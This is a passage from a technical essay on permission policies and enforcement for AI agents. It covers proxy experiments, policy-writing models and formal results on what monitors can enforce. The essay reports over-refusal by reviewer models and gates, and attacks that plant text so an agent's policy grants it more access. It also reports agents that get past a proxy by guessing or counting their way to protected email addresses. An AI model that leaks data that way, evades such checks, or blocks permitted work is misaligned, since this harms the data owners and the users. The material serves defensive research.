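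Automated analysis could in principle detect that a rule refuses everything, although the analysis available for Cedar doesn't cover Dogwood's history conditions. No analysis of the spending limit could show what the customer meant by "no more than". The customer has to express the same wish a second way, as AWS's documentation does for most of its examples by listing short sequences of calls with the engine's decision on each. A bank manager who can't read Dogwood can still see from such a list that the third $1,000 payment is refused, and can object.

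A person would also review one policy per task instead of dozens of actions. Claude Code users seem to read plans more carefully than permission prompts, so they might read a policy carefully too. But plans are in plain language and describe work the user cares about, so a list of permissions may get less attention.

The model that drafts the policy may need to read untrusted text to do so. Given only the request "pay the attached invoice", it can't name the account to be paid, but if it reads the invoice, whoever wrote the invoice can influence the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues list predicting policies from a mixture of trusted and untrusted text as an open research problem.

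### What a model does without explicit rules

A capable model might not need a policy at all if it had reliable facts about each tool. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested something close to this. Their system collects facts about tools, such as whether a tool reads credentials or changes remote data, and combines them with facts about the task. They then had three programs decide whether to allow each action:

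- A solver that derives decisions from written logical rules.
- Ordinary Python code with the checks written by hand.
- An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, that read the same facts along with detailed policy instructions.

All three programs got all 20 scenarios right, 12 of which involved a single call and eight a sequence. Ravindran and Deochake then removed the explicit rules, a table of risky combinations and a fixed list of reasons for a decision from the model's instructions, but left the facts unchanged. The model's score fell to 15 because it blocked four permitted scenarios and allowed one forbidden one. The published scores imply that only six scenarios were permitted, so the model blocked two thirds of them.

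The Python code also performed worse when the researchers removed its rules about combinations. It still classified every individual call correctly, but it allowed four forbidden sequences. One of the paper's examples combines a database tool with a client for updating GitHub projects. Each is acceptable by itself, but using one after the other can send private records to an outside service.

The perfect scores are weak evidence for ToolGuardian, because the researchers designed the scenarios alongside the rules. The drop is more informative, because the model still had information about what each tool did and what the task allowed, but made more mistakes without instructions on how to weigh them. The test used only one model and 20 scenarios, so the size of the drop could easily differ with other models or scenarios.

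Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that written rules can be wrong. "Determinism is not the same as correctness", they write, since a solver will apply a mistaken rule every time. Almost all the effort went into choosing the vocabulary, writing the rules, finding the legitimate exceptions and checking the results, and almost none into running the solver.

More information about the tools didn't always help either. In a separate test, the solver decided whether to admit 16 tools, half of them malicious. With evidence from running the tools, it judged 14 correctly. When the researchers added an analysis of the source code, it caught one more malicious tool but rejected two harmless ones, so the total fell to 13. One of those two controlled a terminal, and its ordinary functions looked dangerous in the analysis. Somebody who knew why an organisation wanted that tool could have written an exception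 for it.

### Four possible authors

The people who could write an agent's policy each know something the others don't, and so does the agent:

| Author | Knows | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the data | Who may see it and what harm a leak would do | What other people's agents will need it for |
| Administrator | The organisation's systems and each employee's duties | What an employee wants today |
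| User | The purpose of the task | Side effects on systems and data that belong to others |
| Agent | Which steps the task turns out to require | Whether something it read has misled it |

These differences are a reason to divide the policy between them. The owner and the administrator can set outer limits in advance, and the user's request can narrow them for one task:

allowed = owner's limits ∩ administrator's limits ∩ needs of the task

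In the GitLab example, the project's owner might forbid any agent to delete it, and the administrator might let this developer's agents read and comment across the team's projects. The request then narrows that access to issue 745. Most of the policy needs to be written only once, and if the limit for a particular request, which is the least reliable part, is wrong, the owner's and administrator's limits still apply.

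Anyone in this arrangement can make the policy stricter without adding to the risk of leaks or damage, but loosening a rule should require the agreement of whoever set it. For example, if issue 745 depends on another issue in the same project, the user can let the agent read that one too, but the user has no authority to do so if the second issue is in a colleague's private project. Claude Code gives administrators some control of this kind through managed settings, which let them fix a default permission mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. But its reviewer can let a developer's written exception override one of the company's softer prohibitions.

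An agent may propose changes to its policy, since it often discovers the need first, but it should not approve them. A program that can edit its own policy effectively has every permission the policy could grant. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. It also leaves the system's designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval.

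Nandakumara divides responsibility inside a company in a similar way. The business leader who approved the agent's use should answer for the outcome, and the head of security should be responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly somebody can stop it. He says that in practice, security ends up owning business decisions when the company names nobody else. The security team then has to write rules for work whose purpose it may not understand.

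### Passing authority on

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, which then needs permissions of its own. The safe principle is that authority only shrinks along the way:

rights(helper) ⊆ rights(agent) ∩ needs(subtask)

Suppose the agent that summarises and emails a project's issues starts a helper to read them. The helper needs read access to that project's issues but not the email tool. If it has only that access and instructions planted in an issue take it over, it can't send anything out, although the text it returns may still mislead the first agent.

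The agencies recommend setting privileges separately for each subtask and revoking any extra ones as soon as the subtask ends. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. Where agents delegate, each delegation should have an explicit expiry time and leave a record of the chain of grants. Without that record, an investigator who finds that a helper agent deleted a file might be unable to trace which person's authority it used.

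Reducing authority at each delegation doesn't help if the first agent has more authority than the person instructing it should have. One of the agencies' scenarios is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group.

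Limiting the agent to the insider's own permissions would protect the logs, but it would probably also prevent the patching, because an ordinary employee can't install software on everyone's computers. The policy has to describe the agent's duty instead: it may install approved patches when an employee asks, and it may not alter logs. Rushby specified his print server in the same way. The agencies also recommend holding requests to delete logs until a person approves them.

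### What official guidance asks for

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Each agent should have only the privileges its task requires and use only approved versions of approved tools. A central policy service should check every request while the agent runs.

The agencies insist on checking each request because permissions go out of date. In another scenario, a customer-support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on it, so an attacker who compromises one of its components can reach account functions that should have needed a new check. They also warn that an incomplete or outdated list of permissions can let an agent reach resources it was never meant to have. A policy therefore needs somebody to maintain it after the first version, as SELinux's did.

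None of this explains how to turn "comment on GitLab issue 745" into a set of permissions. The agencies' examples of excessive access are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Each program has one job, and a competent administrator could list the access it needs. For less predictable work, the agencies mostly avoid the problem by recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would have excluded Steinberger's restoration of a whole Mac. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process could be simplified or dropped before giving it to an agent.

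After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a July 2026 test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to limit permissions to the minimum needed for approved tasks and added that autonomy should increase only as assurance improves. OpenAI had deliberately left off some usual safeguards for the test, as the agency acknowledged, so the incident does not represent ordinary use.

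Officials disagree about some of the details. Matt Garman of AWS treats the employee's permissions as the most an agent should have, but Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for an IT programme at the US Department of Agriculture, doesn't want agents to inherit them at all. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles", he told a conference that MeriTalk (2026) covered. He thinks today's models are too immature for that without very good risk management.

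At the same event, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. If he is right about staffing, the written policy has to settle more cases in advance, because fewer people will be available to decide the rest.

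## What enforcement prevents and what it costs in useful work

Even a carefully written policy can let harmful calls through or refuse calls the user needs. The balance between these errors is hard to measure because an agent that does something forbidden at the user's request has, in one sense, completed its task.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, measured harm and usefulness separately for a system called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). They all work at Redpanda Data, a software company with its own production version of OBPE, so they have an interest in the result.

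### A proxy that edits requests and replies

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise one team's issues in Jira, a program for tracking work. The credential opens many other projects too, and some issues contain passwords or private notes. OBPE is a proxy between the agent and Jira, and it keeps the credential. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The platform tells the proxy which agent is calling, so the agent cannot pose as another one. A connector written for Jira translates the call into an operation, a resource and the fields involved.
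2. The rules deny the call, permit it or hold it for a decision from outside the agent.
3. If they permit it, the proxy can narrow the query before sending it on, for example by adding the condition that issues must belong to this team.
4. When Jira replies, the proxy drops any records the rules exclude, removes protected fields and masks text that looks like a password. The agent receives what remains.

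A gateway that can only allow or deny calls would give the agent either the issue with the password in it or no issue.

The rules come from two authors. The owner of the data sets a ceiling, and whoever is responsible for a particular agent can add rules that lower it:

conditions on the query = owner's conditions and agent's conditions

record limit = min(owner's limit, agent's limit)

visible fields = owner's fields ∩ agent's fields

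Suppose the owner allows access to the titles and statuses of 500 records, and the agent's own rules allow titles and customer emails from at most 100 records. The agent can then get up to 100 titles. It gets no emails, because the owner never granted them, and no statuses, because its own rules leave them out.

### What the experiment counted

Millstone and colleagues wrote 71 tasks for mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT requests. Many tasks shared a scenario, so the researchers grouped them into 35 clusters. They ran every task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and safeguards, for a total of 3,621 trials.

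The main comparison used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each had six data-handling rules in its prompt and ran both with the proxy and without it. The researchers measured three main outcomes:

- Security failure: protected data enters the agent's context, an exact protected value appears in the final answer, or a forbidden change takes effect. The logs settle this.
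- Task fulfilment: a judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, finds that the agent did the requested job, even if the policy should have stopped it.
- Safe and useful completion: the judge finds that the agent did the permitted work without revealing a protected fact, and the logs show the expected tool use and no security failure.

If a user asks for a forbidden change and the agent makes it, the trial counts as both a fulfilled task and a security failure. If the proxy blocks the change, the trial counts as neither. In both cases, the agent gets no credit for safe and useful completion.

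| Outcome | No rules, no proxy | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt, plus the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure of any kind | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilment | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

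The last 0.2% consists of two trials in which agents worked out a protected email address that they had never received.

The drop from 57.6% to 0.2% overstates the reduction to expect in a new scenario, because scenarios with more variations count for more. One scenario's cluster contains 12 tasks, while 23 clusters contain only one. The planned analysis compares each task with and without the proxy and weights every cluster equally. By that measure, the proxy reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 27.7 to 54.9) and increased safe and useful completion by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). With GPT-5 as the judge instead, the increase in safe and useful completion was 19.1 points.

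### Why fulfilment fell and safe completion rose

Out of every 100 trials with only the prompt rules, agents fulfilled about 79 tasks, but only 22 safely. With the proxy, they fulfilled 61, including 59 safely. The proxy reduced the number of tasks fulfilled, but most of those fulfilled without it involved a security failure.

Much of the drop in fulfilled tasks came from work the policy was supposed to stop. The policy denied ten of the 71 tasks and held two for approval, but the judge still counted a task as fulfilled only if the requested operation was done. Agents behind the proxy therefore fulfilled none of the twelve. The two held tasks could not have succeeded, because the version tested never sends a held call.

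The twelve tasks make up 16.9% of the total, so they account for at most 16.9 of the 18.2 percentage points by which fulfilment fell. The remaining loss, at least 1.3 points, was in permitted work. It was probably larger, because agents without the proxy are unlikely to have fulfilled all twelve tasks. With the proxy, agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which it was meant to edit a request or reply.

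The definition of a security failure also favours the proxy, because without the proxy the agent receives the whole record, and protected data may enter its context however carefully it behaves. A company that only wants to keep secrets out of final answers could get most of the benefit from the six prompt rules, which reduced exact disclosures from 27.5% to 3.7%. But those rules did little to stop forbidden changes, and a hijacked agent could later send out anything in its context.

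The experiment cannot show how often OBPE would refuse ordinary work by mistake. Only five of the 71 tasks required the proxy to pass every call through unchanged, whereas most calls in a normal office might need no change. Agents completed these five tasks 90.0% of the time, and the agents rather than the proxy may have caused some of the failures. Millstone and colleagues say that five tasks are too few to estimate a false-refusal rate.

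OBPE's developers also chose the tasks and policies themselves. The mock services were simpler than the real ones, and a fault in them sometimes broadened a search or lost its sorting order. Excluding the 116 affected trials lowered the security result only slightly, from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

### Editing records or reviewing answers

In a further test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers added the proxy's functions in stages:

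| Functions in use | No security failure | Task fulfilment | Safe and useful completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking calls, narrowing queries and dropping records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Also masking fields and restricting changes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also masking secrets within text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

Rules that allowed or blocked whole calls and whole records prevented fewer than half of the failures, because a permitted record often contained something protected. Editing the records to mask protected content prevented the rest, but reduced fulfilment by about nine points. The 100% prevention rate applies only to these tasks, since masking by pattern can miss a secret in an unfamiliar format.

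The researchers also tried replacing the proxy with a reviewing model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each message the agent wrote to the user and either passed it or replaced it. Security failures occurred in 58.6% of those trials, and only 19.7% were completed both safely and usefully. Task fulfilment fell from 66.2% with the proxy to 58.7% with the reviewer, because the reviewer sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. The reviewer also required 930 extra model calls.

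This reviewer saw the agent's messages only after the tools had run, so it couldn't keep data out of the agent's context or undo a change. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review decide before an action runs, so the result doesn't apply to them.

### Gates on an airline's bookings

Enforcement can also increase the amount of work done correctly. Reddy, Challaram and Basu tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The airline's policy is in the agent's instructions, but its tools carry out any properly formed call, even one the policy forbids. An agent can cancel a ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation, see no error and tell the customer that nothing went wrong. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

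Reddy and colleagues added four gates, written in ordinary code, that check the booking database before a change goes through. If a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. To audit the gates, they counted each block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include that call either.

| Gate | What it blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that is ineligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 of 161 |
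| Reading first | Changing a record the agent has not read in this session | 70 of 90 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 of 9 |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 2 of 42 |

The benchmark counts an attempt as successful if the database ends in the right state. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval: 4.0 to 21.2). The share of tasks the agent got right on all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain in success rate.

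Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while no version without them did so more than once. The cancellation gate checks the booking itself rather than relying on what the customer says.

The gates also did some harm. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, and the cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. A blocked agent doesn't always recover. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the gates made results worse on three tasks. The researchers did not repeat that test.

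Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested them on, and they didn't check whether a more forceful prompt would have worked just as well. In the benchmark's shop tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, similar gates didn't improve results.

These results are compatible with OBPE's lower fulfilment because the two experiments score forbidden requests differently. In τ²-bench, blocking an improper cancellation gives the agent a chance to succeed, whereas under OBPE's measure of task fulfilment the same block would count as an unfinished task.

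### When the policy doesn't fit the work

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested one enforcement system with very different policies. On τ²-bench, the written policies for retail, airline and telecom customer service were translated into rules. Across five Qwen models, task success was 72.7% without enforcement and 70.9% when the agent received an explanation for each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent was told only that the call had not run, success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

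On another benchmark, DTap, the policy let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. On DTap's telecom tasks, which seldom require changes, agents did as well as before. The enforcement system worked the same way throughout, so the losses came mainly from giving read-only access to agents whose tasks required changing data. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the protection would be weaker under a policy that permits legitimate changes.

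A policy written for each task can fit the task more closely. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a model writes rules about the order and content of tool calls before the agent starts. Agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks that use ordinary office and programming software, four models completed 43 of 80 task runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

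A simpler policy that listed the permitted tools for each task did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon. For example, the model writing the list had to allow or forbid the email tool entirely, and it often forbade it. Sapien permits more work because its rules can be more precise, such as allowing email to one recipient.

Some of Sapien's refusals happen because the model writes the policy before reading the data. One rule required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the name in the database was "London Luxury". Writing the rules also takes time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the running time.

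### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two systems needs the same tasks and the same model, because results vary so much with the kind of work, as they did for PACE and CaMeL. The tasks also need to include ordinary work that is hard to plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues classified considerably more as depending on what the agent reads, so the figure is open to dispute. But a system that holds the agent to its first plan will look better on AgentDojo than it would with a user whose instructions are in a file. When Li, Wen and colleagues tested ten defences on AgentDyn, almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

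Counting wrongly refused calls is useful but doesn't replace counting finished tasks. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that an agent may still fail even when every acceptable call goes through. Small refusal rates also add up over a task. AgentDyn's tasks take about seven steps on average. If a policy wrongly refused 2% of calls, independently of one another, about 13% of seven-call tasks would have at least one wrongly refused call.

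Tests of a defence need to let attackers adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks tailored to 12 published defences fully or substantially broke all of them. Rule-based systems have had few tests of this kind. In the OBPE experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked agents on 20 tasks and could rephrase its request after each reply. Security failures occurred in 74.9% of completed runs without the proxy and 0.9% with it, though nobody had told the attacker about the policy.

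Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attacked the policy itself. They tested Progent with a small open model and planted text meant to make Progent's policy-writing model grant more access. Progent reduced the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the new attack succeeded against it only 2.6% of the time. They suspect that disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it, so the result may reflect a weak attack. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type.

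Tiffany and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the agent, so their results don't depend on the attacker's skill. They check whether the policy allows any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This tests a policy better than the usual attack success rate, which also counts attacks the model would have ignored anyway as prevented by the policy. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 64.6% on the full Toolathlon set, where the attacks used tools the task itself needed. The simple tool list ruled out 32.4% of attacks on that set.

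Finally, a comparison should include the work of writing and maintaining the rules. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for τ²-bench's 43 tools, in 583 lines of code that a model helped to draft and people corrected. For DTap, they also prepared reviewed descriptions of 199 tools. OBPE requires a description of the fields a tool returns before it can remove any. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers, in which only 234 declared their output format, so somebody has to write the description for the rest.

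The rules also need auditing once they are running. Reddy and colleagues could find the fault in their baggage gate because the benchmark came with a correct solution for every task. A company has no such solutions to check against, so someone would have to review the blocked calls and decide which ones should have been allowed.

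## What can be proved about a policy and its enforcement

Reddy and colleagues found their faulty baggage gate by testing it, but tests cover only the cases somebody tries. A proof covers every case, though only for the exact statement proved. Suppose a company says its agents can't leak customers' data because a policy forbids it. The company is making four claims at once:

- The rules are consistent. None of them cancels another or permits everything by accident.
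- The enforcer applies the rules. Each decision it makes is the one the rules call for.
- Every action passes the enforcer. The agent has no other route to the data or the outside world.
- The rules express what people want.

Software can automatically prove that a policy is consistent if the policy language is simple enough. People can also prove properties of an enforcer, though usually of a mathematical model of it rather than its code. Proving that every action passes through the enforcer requires a complete list of the routes out of the system, which is much easier to compile for one gateway than for a desktop computer. Nobody can prove that the rules express what people want, because a proof would need a written statement of what they want, and that statement could also be wrong. Rushby's question about what has to be proved for KSOS applies here too.

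### Checking the rules against each other

The two AWS refund rules that conflict for gold customers are a small example of what software can prove. For those customers, they reduce to this:

```
permit when amount < 100
forbid when amount < 500
```

Forbid overrides permit, so if there are no other rules, a refund goes through only when

amount < 100 and amount ≥ 500

No number meets both conditions. Cedar Analysis, the open-source tool that AWS uses for these checks, turns rules into formulas and analyzes all possible requests at once. It can therefore prove that no gold customer will ever get a refund, while someone who tested refunds of $50 and $80 could only suspect it.

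The tool also finds individual rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". It finds rules that always apply, such as one that gives a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.

Its comparison of old and new rules may be more useful, because people easily misjudge a change. One of AWS's rules permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Somebody changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items that used to be refused a discount now gets one, even though the extra condition makes the rules look stricter. The analysis reports that the new rules are more permissive.

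The tool can't determine whether the shop meant to stop these refunds, and Millstone and colleagues add that it covers only decisions to permit or forbid. Cedar Analysis would therefore find no difference between two OBPE policies that permit the same calls but remove different fields from the replies.

Policies written in more expressive languages are harder to analyze completely. FORGE's Datalog engine always reaches a decision on a finite set of facts, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that checks on the rules before deployment, such as a search for contradictions, are not always complete when rules refer to themselves.

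### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Consistent rules are useless if the enforcer can't carry them out. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program and can stop it. The program's run is a sequence of steps, such as an agent's tool calls. The monitor checks each step just before it happens. It has the history of this run, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

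Let p(r) mean that run r is acceptable. A policy P that such a monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions:

| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| P(R) ⇔ ∀r ∈ R: p(r) | A program whose possible runs are the set R obeys the policy exactly when each run is acceptable by itself. |
| ∀t: ¬p(t) ⇒ ∀u: ¬p(tu) | If the run so far, t, is unacceptable, no continuation u can make it acceptable. |
| ∀r: ¬p(r) ⇒ ∃i: ¬p(r[..i]) | Every unacceptable run is already unacceptable after some definite number of steps, i. |

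The monitor has to evaluate each run by itself because it observes only one. It can't let an unacceptable run continue, even if later steps could make the run acceptable, because the program might stop before taking them. It also has to reject an unacceptable run at some definite point, because a rejection postponed forever would not enforce the policy. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, which informally require that some bad thing never happens.

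One of Schneider's examples forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs to track only whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until then, and afterwards stops the program at the first attempt to send. For the developer with the private release plan, the equivalent rule would forbid the agent from sending outside email once it has opened the plan.

By contrast, the monitor can't enforce a rule that a seller must deliver whatever a customer has paid for. It can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver at the next step, so there is no definite point at which the rule has been broken. Nikolaou and colleagues checked a requirement of the same kind for CaMeL, that every incident ticket eventually be resolved or escalated. They could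 check it because CaMeL writes the whole program in advance, whereas a monitor in Schneider's sense has no such program to examine.

A monitor that can only stop the program also can't enforce some safety properties. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. The rule is broken at a definite moment, but stopping the program doesn't prevent this, because the clock keeps running. The monitor could enforce a limit of ten program steps, because stopping the program also stops the step count.

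Schneider's result also explains why the number of blocked attacks is a poor measure of whether a policy is good. Removing further runs never violates a safety property, so a monitor that stops every program immediately enforces every safety property. PACE's path check came close to this when it stopped every AgentDojo attack but also most of the legitimate work.

### Monitors that change actions

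Besides stopping a run, OBPE can narrow a query or remove a field from an update. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They required that the monitor's output always obey the policy, and that a run that already obeys the policy keep its meaning.

The ability to edit doesn't let a monitor enforce any more policies if it must pass on each acceptable action before it sees the next, at least when the program might attempt any sequence of actions. The monitor has to change any partial run that is unacceptable. If later actions could have made that run acceptable, the monitor has altered a run it should have left unchanged. It can therefore still enforce only safety properties.

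The monitor's extra power comes from being able to delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues describe a market where customers take apples and pay for them, and the policy requires every purchase to include both actions. If a customer pays first, the monitor holds the payment back until the customer takes the apples, then releases both actions together. A monitor that could only stop the customer couldn't safely let the payment through, because the customer may never take the apples, and couldn't safely stop the customer, who may be about to take them.

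An edit automaton can enforce any policy that judges runs one at a time, provided every run eventually ends. It withholds the program's actions until the run so far is acceptable. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. For these programs, edit automata can still enforce every reasonable safety property and some policies that are not safety properties.

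However, there is little opportunity to delay an agent's tool calls, because the agent usually needs the result of one call to choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues note that delay can change the behaviour of interactive programs in general. A gateway could hold an email in an outbox until some later condition is met, but if it holds back a database search, the agent lacks the results it needs to continue.

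### Secrets depend on what else could have happened

Noninterference, which Rushby used to give his channel graphs a formal meaning, requires that a secret make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Let Obs(s) be the set of everything the outsider might see when the secret is s. Then for any two possible secrets,

Obs(s₁) = Obs(s₂)

Suppose the release plan names either March or April, and the agent sends an outside contributor a message that names a month. If both the plan and the message have "March", that doesn't establish a leak, because the agent may have copied the month from a public issue and would have written "March" whatever was in the plan. Establishing a leak requires knowing what the agent would have written in a different run, where the plan named April.

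A monitor can even create a leak by stopping runs. Imagine an agent that picks one of the two months without looking at the plan. The company then adds a check that stops any message with the wrong month:

| Month in the plan | Possible messages without the check | Possible messages with the check |
|---|---|---|
| March | March or April | March |
| April | March or April | April |

Without the check, the contributor learns nothing from the message. With it, the message always reveals the plan. Removing runs can never break a safety property, so noninterference isn't one, and Schneider uses an argument of this kind to show that no monitor in his class can enforce exactly this policy. Edit automata can't either, because they also judge one run at a time. (Comparing sets of possible messages is also a weak test for a language model. An agent that could write either month but wrote the true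 one more often would pass it and still give something away.)

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as the one against outside email after the agent has opened the plan. That rule also blocks the harmless message copied from the public issue. The label systems make the same tradeoff. They block some useful work because they decide from a single run, so better engineering alone won't recover all the useful work they block.

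### Two leaks past OBPE

Millstone and colleagues claim only that when OBPE removes a field from a reply, the value is absent from that reply. Their experiment produced two kinds of leak that removing the field doesn't prevent.

In four of 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected email address that the agent had never received. It had seen the person's name and knew the pattern of addresses at that domain, so it guessed the address from them. In some cases it did this while explaining why it would not disclose the address. No protected information had got past the proxy, because the name and the pattern were both permitted, and anyone who knew them could have made the same guess.

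In another trial, the agent discovered parts of a hidden address by searching. The proxy masked the email field in the replies, but the service still let the agent filter records by that field and returned the number of matches:

| Text in the hidden address | Matching records |
|---|---|
| @partner | 2 |
| yara | 1 |
| singh | 1 |

Each search was permitted, and no reply contained an address. The logging detected only exact protected values, so it recorded no failure, and the experiment's very low failure rate doesn't include leaks like this one. One judging model classified the answer as a disclosure, while the other classified it as revealing only that such data existed.

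Database researchers have known since the 1970s that combining permitted counts can reveal a protected fact. Banning every search on a hidden field would stop this leak, but it would also disable rules that legitimately select records by a hidden field. To avoid that, the proxy would have to distinguish conditions that the policy adds from those the agent writes. Other possible defences, which Millstone and colleagues did not test, include rounding the counts, refusing searches that match too few records and limiting the number of searches.

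### Adding a rule without widening access

They did prove a useful result about how OBPE's rules combine. Let T(S) be the set of exchanges with the service that the data owner's rules S allow, and T(S, A) the set allowed when the rules A for a particular agent apply as well. Then

T(S, A) ⊆ T(S)

Nobody can use an agent's rules to recover access that the owner withheld.

The proof relies on how the proxy combines two sets of rules. For record limits, fields and conditions, it keeps only what both sets allow. If the rules lead to different decisions, it takes the stricter one, with refusing a call the strictest, then holding it for approval, then permitting it. None of these operations can enlarge the result. The order of the rules doesn't matter, for the same reason that min(500, 100) equals min(100, 500).

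Even with the theorem, a new permit rule from the owner can widen access. Partial masks are also hard to rank. If one rule shows the first half of a phone number and another shows the last half, neither reveals less than the other.

In plain terms, the proof assumes that:

- The platform identifies the calling agent, without relying on anything the agent writes, and the proxy handles every request and every complete reply.
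- The proxy refuses whatever the owner's rules don't permit. The rules, the credential and the description of the service stay fixed during the comparison.
- When the proxy joins two search conditions, the service applies both. If the proxy can't ensure this, it refuses the call.
- The proxy removes a field from an update only if the service then leaves the stored value unchanged.
- A held call sends nothing to the service, and an approval covers only the exact call that the approver saw.

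In the experiment, the fault in the mock services made 65 searches broader than the proxy had specified, which violated the assumption about search conditions. The theorem was still true, but it didn't apply to those trials.

A proof about the model also doesn't show that the released program matches it. Millstone and colleagues rely on tests for that. They planted faults in the program, and the tests caught all 23 that changed its behaviour on the test cases. This is good evidence that the enforcer applies its rules, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.

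FORGE offers a simpler guarantee, that an action never runs if the rules require its refusal. Palumbo and colleagues built this guarantee into the design, and it holds provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and uses accurate facts. An unnecessary arrow in FORGE's graph of influences may lead it to block harmless work, but a missing arrow is more dangerous because FORGE can then fail to detect that a secret is passing into an email.

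### Commands, clicks and web requests

All these results assume complete mediation, which is difficult to establish for an agent with a command line. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent can also write a script that sends the message and give the script a harmless name.

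A rule about the text of commands therefore has little connection with their effects. Rules about mouse clicks have even less. The table shows what a check at each level could use:

| Level of the check | Example | What a rule can use |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Click at position 640, 412 | The position, which means nothing without the contents of the screen |
| Command line | Run `tidy.py` with Python | The name of the script, but not what it will do |
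| Operating system | Open a file, connect to a machine | The file and the destination, but not the purpose |
| Web request | Add a comment to issue 745 | The operation and the object, if somebody has described the site's requests |

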